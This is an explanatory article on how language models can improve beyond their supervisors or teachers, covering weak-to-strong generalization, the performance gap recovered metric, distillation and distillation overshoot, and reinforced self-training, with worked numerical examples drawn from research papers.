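# How a language model can surpass its supervisor without a stronger teacher

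## What does it mean for a model to surpass its supervisor?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. After a first, general round of training, developers usually improve a model by having it imitate a stronger model, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a reliable checker marks as correct. Both methods require something better than the model to exist already. Weak-to-strong training is the attempt to improve a model beyond its own earlier level, or beyond the quality of whatever supervises it, when no stronger model or reliable checker is available.

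Developers of the most capable models meet this problem first because they have no stronger model to copy. Training on a better model's outputs is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. Developers also lose reliable ways to check a model's work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could grade dependably. A supervisor here is whatever supplies the training signal, which may be a person, another model, a list of correct answers, or a program that runs the output and reports the result.

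### From pretraining to reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. The model assigns a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T the probability P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁), and training increases the logarithm of this product, summed over all the texts. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

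The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

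In this further training, called fine-tuning, developers keep adjusting the weights, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to reproduce the response.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this sampling, and it means the same question can get a different answer each time. Much of the work on weak-to-strong improvement depends on sampling. If a model answers a question twenty times, some of the answers will often be better than its average, and a training method can try to find those and build on them.

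In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own responses, without being shown correct ones. The training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). The goal is a policy with the highest possible average reward.

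Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning the scores into changes in the model. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how it draws a group of answers to one question and computes each answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and succeeds once. The correct answer scores above average, so training makes its tokens more likely and the tokens of the three failures less likely. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

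### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

Papers use the phrase for two different things, and it is easy to carry a result from one to the other by mistake.

In *Interactive Evolution* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the weak model is the one being trained, and it becomes stronger than it was. The paper contrasts three ways to do this. In "distill-then-finetune", a stronger model such as GPT-4 writes the training examples. In reinforced self-training, the model trains on its own answers, guided by a reward model, a separate model trained to score outputs, usually on human judgements. In environment-guided self-training, the paper's own proposal, the model's actions run in a web browser or a code interpreter, and the results determine what it learns from. *Interactive Evolution* describes this method as making an existing model stronger without using a stronger model or a reward model.

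Burns and colleagues used a small model as the weak supervisor of a much more capable pretrained model. The small model labelled a set of examples, and the capable model trained on those labels, including the errors. The capable model then outperformed its supervisor, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization. The experiment is an analogy for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

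A model can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the other. A small model trained on GPT-4's answers can improve greatly and still be worse than GPT-4, and Xu and colleagues treat the teacher's ability as an upper bound on the student's here. A GPT-4 student can beat a GPT-2-level supervisor and still fall well short of what it could do if trained on correct labels. Later work uses the vocabulary even more loosely. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) uses the differences between a strong model and a weaker one to improve the strong model, which still trains on correct targets and isn't trained to imitate the weak one.

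### Better than what?

Researchers measure a model's improvement against three standards, which are its earlier self, its supervisor, and the same model trained on true labels. The earlier self is the least demanding standard and the model trained on true labels is the most demanding. Burns and colleagues call the latter the strong ceiling and intend it to represent everything the model can bring to the task.

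*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines surpassing the supervisor as L(student) < L(supervisor), where L is the expected error measured against the truth. The student is trained to match the supervisor's labels without access to the truth, so it can surpass the supervisor only if it departs from those labels where they are wrong.

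To place a student between its supervisor and its ceiling, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 70%, and the same student trained on true labels gets 80%. Then PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so training on the supervisor's labels recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor at 60%, 1 if it reached 80%, and −0.25 if it got 55%.

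PGR doesn't measure the absolute size of the gain or whether training improved the student. Scores of 60%, 60.5% and 61% also give a PGR of 0.5, though the student beats its supervisor by only half a point. The formula also omits the student's score before training. If the student in the first example could already answer 72% of the questions before anyone trained it on the weak labels, training made it worse, even though it passed its supervisor and recovered half the gap.

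The ceiling also depends on how well a given training recipe uses the true labels. Chen, Ma and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on about 29,400 mathematics problems. Training with GRPO and a reward for verified correct answers raised its average score on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 19.1% to 21.9%. Their own method, which used the problems without the answers, raised it to 45.5%. Anyone who took the GRPO run as the ceiling would compute a PGR far above 1. Yao and colleagues show in a mathematical model of learning that a student trained on true labels can also end up below its weak supervisor. This happens when the concept is sufficiently hard and the student starts from random weights, so the gap that PGR measures exists there only if the student has been effectively pretrained.

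PGR is still the standard measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one in judging which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The researchers also tried another of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. A PGR describes one pair of models on one task, so I would not take 0.97 to mean that the problem is nearly solved.

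### One answer or many

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

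pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k answers contains no correct one. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

A model can solve far more problems when given many attempts than when given one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one sample per problem (pass@1). With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of them (pass@100), but picking out that program required access to the tests. When the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%. A training method that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@100 unchanged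 has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Where supervision can come from

The table runs roughly from the richest supervision to the thinnest.

| Source | What the student gets | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher | Full answers, or a probability for every possible next token | A better model |
| Reward model | A score for any response, including essays and advice | Judgements to train it on, usually human |
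| Answer key | Right or wrong, for the final answer | Questions with stored correct answers |
| Environment | Success or failure, perhaps an error message or a changed web page | Somewhere to run the output, and a test of success |
| Weaker model | A label for each question, some of them wrong | A model that does better than guessing |
| Unlabelled questions alone | Nothing from outside | The questions, and the model's own answers |

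The order is rough because richness has more than one dimension, including the amount of signal per answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however many tokens the attempt contains. A 5,000-token proof gets the same "correct" as a one-line sum, while a teacher that scores every token gives thousands of signals for that proof.

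Sources of reward also differ in reliability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) divides tasks into verifiable ones, where an answer can match a definite truth or code can run, and non-verifiable ones such as creative writing, where the reward has to come from people or models standing in for them. A reward model covers more tasks than an answer key, but it only estimates quality, and training may lead the student to responses that it overrates.

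Some methods also combine sources, which can be easy to miss. The environment that Xu and colleagues use for mathematics runs the model's Python code, but whether the solution is judged correct depends on a known answer to the problem, so their method needs that answer even though it needs no stronger model.

The evidence for the bottom of the table is mixed. Chen, Ma and colleagues got their large gains from unlabelled questions after 50 training steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs mostly failed over prolonged training. Rewarding the model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting, and rewarding agreement with the majority of its answers worked only for models already specialised in mathematics. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different training signals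 and different lengths of training.

### Where could the improvement come from?

Without a stronger teacher, a model's improvement has to come from some other source. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the difficulty using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. A model that trains only on its own outputs is processing information it already has. Yet Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, note that some methods without outside supervision have matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

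A model may surpass its supervisor by drawing on knowledge it already has from pretraining. A base model may have what a task needs but fail to use it when prompted. A weak supervisor would then only need to indicate which skill to apply, without teaching it. Burns and colleagues gave this as their reason for expecting students to outdo their supervisors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains post-training in general in a similar way. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training.

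Extra computation is another source of improvement. A developer can sample, say, fifty answers to each question, select one, and train the model to give that answer on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a computational phenomenon because the information was already in the model but took a lot of computation to extract.

Selection only helps if the selector can tell good answers from bad, which may be easier than producing good answers. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Similarly, computing the probability a language model gives to a finished response is easy, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt.

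The remaining possible source of new information is the outside world. When a program crashes or a click opens the wrong page, the result may contain information that is new to the model. The data-processing inequality does not limit a model that learns from such results, because new data keeps arriving from outside.

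## Can a student outdo the teacher it imitates?

A student model sometimes ends up better than its teacher, depending on what it copies, how far the copying goes and what else it learns from. Developers mostly use distillation to move a large model's abilities into a smaller, cheaper one, and they accept that the copy will usually be a little worse.

### How distillation works

In the simplest version, the developer has the teacher answer a large set of prompts, then fine-tunes the student on the answers, including their intermediate reasoning, as though they were correct. Training adjusts the student most at the tokens it had considered unlikely. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on such answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. They estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

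A written answer contains only one of the tokens the teacher might have produced at each position. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can use information about all of those tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.9, Sydney 0.08 and everything else 0.02. The written answer will most likely contain only Canberra, while the probabilities also show that Sydney is the most plausible mistake.

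To train on these probabilities, developers usually minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. It falls to about 0.04 when the student reaches 0.8 and 0.2, and it is zero only when the two models' probabilities match exactly. Training on the teacher's written answers moves the student toward the same probabilities less directly, because over many samples each token appears about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply.

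In both versions, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes when writing on its own, it has to continue from a situation it never saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token. Thinking Machines used the reverse KL divergence, which for each token the student wrote comes to

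log p(token) − log q(token)

averaged over the student's own text. Training makes a token less likely where this difference is large, meaning that the student thought the token much more probable than the teacher did. The direction of the divergence and the choice of whose text to use are separate decisions, and some on-policy methods use the forward version.

Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases where the student's reasoning first went wrong. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. Training the model that scored 60% in this way raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation needed to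 reach 70% with more teacher-written answers.

The student still has to write something the teacher's scores can improve. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this on synthetic tasks with four models. When the teacher had a skill the students lacked, the students' accuracy on the training prompts rose from near zero to above 95%. When the teacher had facts the students lacked, accuracy never went much above 30%, and the students kept spreading their probability over candidate answers they couldn't tell apart.

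### Why the teacher looks like a ceiling

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states a common view, that on-policy distillation alone is "bounded by the capability of its teacher". The argument is that the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and a student with the same probabilities will do exactly as well as the teacher.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this for several teachers, whom they call experts. An expert chosen at random answers each question, and the student sees unlimited data. It then learns the average of the experts' probabilities,

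p(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and k is the number of experts. The student's expected score is therefore the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed the best of the numbers that go into it.

The proof assumes that the student copies perfectly, samples from the copied probabilities unchanged, and learns only from the experts. Real students often stay below the ceiling anyway. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that on-policy distillation raised the single-attempt accuracy of every small student tested, but left them all below the teacher, with the smallest furthest behind. Their single-attempt accuracy also stayed below what they could achieve before distillation when given many attempts. But a student can surpass its teacher when one of the three assumptions fails.

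### Averaging out errors

Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single teacher. With five such teachers, it would be right about 68% of the time. If the teachers always made the same mistakes, the majority would stay at 60% no matter how many teachers there were.

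A student can produce this vote without anyone counting. If it trains on all three teachers' answers and two of them said yes to a question, it learns to give yes a probability of two thirds. It is right 60% of the time overall if it samples from its learned probabilities, consistent with the proof, but 64.8% of the time if it always picks the more likely answer. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and close to 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

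Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the text of game records, drawing on about a billion human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models got no board, no rules and no player ratings, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Each played 300 games against the engine Stockfish, set at three strength levels.

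At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time and blunder in different places, so the most common move in a position is often sound.

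The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players vary less in their mistakes, and the moves in common positions were less varied in their games. They suggest that averaging out the mistakes of players rated 1000 gives play at about 1500, but that doing the same with players rated 1500 doesn't give play at 2000. They also say that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

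With enough variety, the effect can be very large. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had 20% of the facts right. After training on text by all of them, GPT-2, a small language model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. On average, 20 experts gave the true answer to a question, while the other 80 gave many different false ones.

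Real people often share misconceptions, which a vote can't remove. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the best expert. One works when people write more about what they know, so that most of the text on a legal question comes from lawyers. The other combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model trained on both may be able to say where the book's author was born, though neither expert could.

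### Students the same size as their teachers

A student can also surpass a single teacher with the same design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on labelled pictures, then trained a second one of the same design, from a different random start, to match the first one's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the student had a lower error rate than its teacher for all four sizes of one network type, DenseNet. For the smallest size, the teacher's error rate was 18.25% and the student's was 16.95%. On the easier CIFAR-10, the student did better in five of eight cases.

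Part of the benefit seems to come from the probabilities of wrong answers, which indicate how similar the categories are. But when Furlanello and colleagues shuffled those probabilities among the wrong categories, the smallest student still beat its teacher, with an error of 17.84%. It also beat its teacher when they simply gave more weight to pictures on which the teacher was confident. The teacher's confidence therefore helps by itself, perhaps because it reduces the influence of unclear or badly labelled pictures.

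These students had more outside help than the name suggests. Teachers on CIFAR generally reach 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so the student gets the true labels through its teacher's top answers. Language-model teachers were much further from perfect on the training text, and the method worked only when the student also trained on the true next words. It then lowered perplexity from 80.05 to 76.97 for a small model and from 71.87 to 68.56 for a larger one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

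Furlanello and colleagues also tried weaker teachers and found that a student can surpass its teacher but still do much worse than if it had trained on the labels directly. A DenseNet that learned from a network with 30.05% error reached 24.93%, while the same DenseNet reached 17.69% when it trained on the labels. A teacher with 20.88% error helped slightly, bringing the student to 17.52%.

Averaging several generations of students gave further gains. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later found on CIFAR-10 that such an average did worse than an average of networks trained independently from scratch. We would expect this from the voting argument if each generation inherits some of its teacher's mistakes.

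### Overshooting the teacher

A student can also surpass its teacher partway through training and then fall back. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found this in agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task, and called it distillation overshoot. They used three text-based tests: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). In each, a small student attempted the tasks, and a much larger teacher from the same model family supplied its probabilities for every token of the student's actions.

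On ALFWorld, the Gemma E4B student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, well above its 31-billion-parameter teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% by the end of training. The table gives the success rates in all six settings, in percent. Its last column shows results for a modified method that protects the student's successful actions.

| Student and test | Teacher | Student before | Student's peak | Student at the end | End, with protection |
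|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, ALFWorld | 68.9 | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma E4B, WebShop | 38.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma E4B, ScienceWorld | 61.1 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ALFWorld | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, WebShop | 34.1 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ScienceWorld | 42.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |

With ordinary distillation, the student outperformed its teacher in five of the six settings. The peak scores are somewhat inflated because Zhong and colleagues used the test results to pick the best point in training.

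The proposed explanation is that distillation corrects the student's wrong decisions faster than it weakens correct decisions that differ from the teacher's. In one episode the student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. At first it gave the action "go to microwave" a probability below 0.0001, but by the fifteenth update training had raised this to 0.87. Over the same period the probability of the already correct "heat apple" fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave it only 0.076. The student could now do the task, because the gain on the first action mattered more than the loss on the second.

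The erosion follows from the loss. A model computes a raw score z(v), called a logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of the forward KL divergence with respect to a logit is

∂KL / ∂z(v) = p(v) − q(v)

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. If the student gives a token 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the slope is +0.5 and training pushes the token down. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the action worked.

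After its performance peaks, the student loses more from imitating the teacher than it gains. The Qwen student's average probability for successful actions to which the teacher gave a very low probability fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. Zhong and colleagues looked at 25 tasks that this student could do at its peak but not at the end, and in 22 of them a crucial action lost at least half its probability within five updates of the peak. The losses were largest on tasks that the teacher never solved, while the student kept nearly all of its success on tasks the teacher always solved.

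A small mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions, so the chance of success is p₁ × p₂. The teacher makes each correctly with probability 0.83, and succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The student begins with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.10, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. Training moves each probability towards the teacher's according to

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) × (qᵢ − pᵢ)

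where λᵢ is the speed at which that decision changes. Zhong and colleagues set the speed to 1 for the weak decision and 0.025 for the strong one. The weak decision climbs close to 0.83 while the strong one is still near 0.99, and success peaks at 82.0%. The strong decision then slowly declines as well, and success settles at the teacher's 68.9%.

These speeds illustrate the effect and weren't fitted to data. Still, the model implies that a student that starts below its teacher on both decisions can never overshoot, because each probability rises towards the teacher's without crossing it. It also implies that the imitation loss falls the whole time, so a developer who watched only that loss would see no reason to stop at the peak.

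Stopping early also can't keep all the gains, because performance peaks at different times on different tasks. With the Gemma student, performance on ALFWorld tasks that involve looking at an object peaked at update 15 and then fell from 74.2% to 28.0%, while on heating and cooling tasks it peaked at update 30 and held.

Zhong and colleagues instead protect individual actions. If an episode succeeds and the teacher gives one of its actions a lower probability than the student does, their method drops the teacher's signal for that action. It also pushes the action's probability back up whenever it falls below 0.5. The student still learns from the teacher on all other actions. In all six settings the student finished above both its teacher and the best score ordinary distillation reached at any point in training, though for Gemma on ScienceWorld it beat the teacher by only 0.6 points. Most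 of the gain came from dropping the teacher's signal, which by itself brought the two students to 87.8% and 87.0% on ALFWorld. The 0.5 floor alone brought them to 84.5% and 72.6%.

The fix needs someone or something other than the teacher to report whether each episode succeeded. A household simulator does this automatically, but there may be no such report for an essay or a piece of advice. Zhong and colleagues also assume that the reports are reliable.

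The source of the student's strengths is less clear. In the two-decision model, the student has its strength from the start. But for Gemma on ALFWorld, the actions that the method protected had a median probability of 0.002 before training and 0.88 when the method began protecting them. The student had evidently learned most of them during training, even though the teacher disfavoured them, and the two-decision model doesn't explain how. The detailed analysis covers only ALFWorld, and the study tested only two pairs of models.

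In other recent work, students surpassed their teachers after researchers changed the imitation target. Chen, Bai and colleagues worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their internal sub-networks for each token. They made a teacher by switching on more sub-networks in a copy of the model and training it with checkable rewards, then distilled the teacher back into the original. The final student often beat this teacher. One likely reason is that their loss multiplies the change from the original model to the teacher by a factor above 1, which sets a target beyond the teacher. If the original gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.6, doubling the change in log-odds would set a target of about 0.77. This helps when the teacher has moved in the right direction, but it would also exaggerate the teacher's mistakes.

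In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. The same student stayed below the teacher when trained with ordinary on-policy distillation, so distillation does not guarantee that a student will outperform its teacher by the end of training.

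### Weak teachers in pretraining

All these teachers were at least roughly as good as the student at the start. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, asked whether a clearly weaker teacher can help during pretraining, when the student is still learning from ordinary text. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each then helped to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a mixture,

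loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the true next token) + α × KL(q ‖ p)

and for each teacher they tried six values of α between 0.2 and 1. They compared the result with the same student trained on the same text without a teacher. The gains here are therefore gains over what the student would have reached alone.

Most of the teachers helped, including several that were worse than the student trained alone. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens had a perplexity of 20.6 on text from outside the training collection, while the student alone had 15.7. This teacher improved the student's perplexity by 1.6% on such text but worsened it by 0.3% on text like the training data. A teacher that matched the student in size and training improved perplexity by 3.5% on outside text and 1.0% on text like the training data. Only the two weakest teachers made the student worse on everything. Weak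 teachers worked best with a low α, which makes the student learn mostly from the true text.

The gains on question-answering tests are harder to trust. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy by 1.3% relative to its baseline, or about half a percentage point. But when Lu and Liu trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the random seed, its average accuracy was 42.9% one time and 42.2% the other, so a gain of half a point could easily be chance. Large students also benefited less, and the smallest teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student 3.2% worse on text like the training data.

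Stronger teachers weren't always better either. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's test accuracy by 4.3%, while the largest raised it by 2.8%. The same pattern appears after pretraining. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, of four teachers for one small student, the best-performing was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's correct answers from the incorrect ones. Thinking Machines also chose an 8-billion-parameter teacher over a 32-billion-parameter one for its mathematics experiment because the smaller one worked slightly better.

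### What distillation assumes

Distillation usually assumes a teacher that is better than the student at the task, and close enough to it that the student can follow. A student can surpass its teacher only if it gets right some questions that the teacher gets wrong. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into questions where the student has the lower error and questions where the teacher does. The student does better overall if its advantage on the first group is larger than its deficit on the second. For example, suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 questions right. A student that misses 6 of those 70 but solves 10 of the other 30 gets 74.

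Feng and colleagues use this to decide how closely to imitate the teacher on each example. They first fine-tune both models on the task and measure each one's loss against the correct answer. The weight on imitation is then

student's loss / (student's loss + teacher's loss)

and the rest of the weight goes to the correct answer. Where the student's loss is 1 and the teacher's is 3, imitation gets a weight of only 0.25. The method requires correct answers for the whole training set.

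Differences help a student outdo its teacher only if something favours the better of two conflicting answers. Feng and colleagues use correct answers for this, Lu and Liu use the true next token, and the protected agents use reports of success. A group of teachers needs none of these if their errors are independent, because the right answer then tends to be the most common one. But if most of the teachers answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a student that takes their most common answer will repeat the error.

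## What does reinforced self-training need in order to work?

Reinforced self-training needs a model that already answers some questions correctly and a scorer that can pick out those answers.

### The loop

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the current model.
2. Score every answer.
3. Discard the answers with low scores.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest, and start again with the improved model.

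Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts at one problem, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. Given 1,000 such problems, the model would find correct solutions to about 830 of them, compared with about 200 if it had one attempt at each. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves a training set of only correct solutions, even though 80% of the model's answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on this set then makes the model more likely to give a correct solution on its first attempt.

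The same arithmetic shows why the loop stalls on very hard problems. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a correct answer, and reaching 83% would take about 1,800 attempts. If it never succeeds, extra attempts don't help. Training on easier problems may still raise its success rate on the hard ones, which is one reason to repeat the loop.

### A reward model as the scorer

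In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to machine translation. Because a sentence has many good translations, they scored outputs with a reward model called Metric X rather than checking for a match with a stored answer.

ReST splits the loop into a Grow step and an Improve step. In the Grow step, the model translates each sentence many times, and the researchers add its translations to the original human ones. In the Improve step, they fine-tune the model on this collection with the loss

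J(θ) = average of F(x, y; τ) × L(x, y; θ)

where F is 1 if translation y of sentence x has a reward above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and L is a training loss. The ordinary fine-tuning loss worked better than several more elaborate ones from reinforcement learning. The researchers then raise the threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tune the latest model again on the smaller and better set that remains. Sampling is expensive, so several Improve steps reuse the translations from one Grow step.

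On a set of German sentences to translate into English, a model trained only on human translations got an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding its own unfiltered translations to its training data raised this to 71.9, so the samples alone did little. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps drawing new samples as it trains, reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step provides. It also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left this score unchanged.

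The gains were less clear when people judged the translations. Human raters scored every version of ReST above the model trained only on human translations, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's, and they favoured a single Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translations become less like the original model's. When they sampled 200 translations per sentence and chose the one with the highest reward, ReST got the maximum possible reward and scored higher than the human reference translations. This is more likely because the reward model is limited than because the translations were better than any person's.

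### Correct answers and unit tests as the scorer

Mathematics and programming allow a much simpler scorer. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, they compared the final answer with an answer key. For APPS, a collection of programming problems, they ran the code on unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for particular inputs. They called their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between two steps.

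The aim is to increase the probability that the model answers a question x correctly, which is

s(x) = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, r(x, y) is the reward, and the sum runs over every possible answer. There are far too many answers to add up, so EM works with a lower bound. For any probabilities q(y | x) that we assign to the answers,

log s(x) ≥ E_q[log r(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

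where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q. The first term is 0 if q includes only correct answers, and minus infinity if it includes any wrong ones.

The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × r(x, y) / s(x)

This is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Sampling and filtering produce answers from exactly this distribution. The M-step keeps q fixed and adjusts the model to increase the average of log p(y | x) over those answers, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

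Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.15, a different correct solution with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise. Filtering gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence is log 5, so the bound equals −log 5, or log 0.2, the log of the model's success rate. Any change to the model that raises the bound must therefore raise the success rate.

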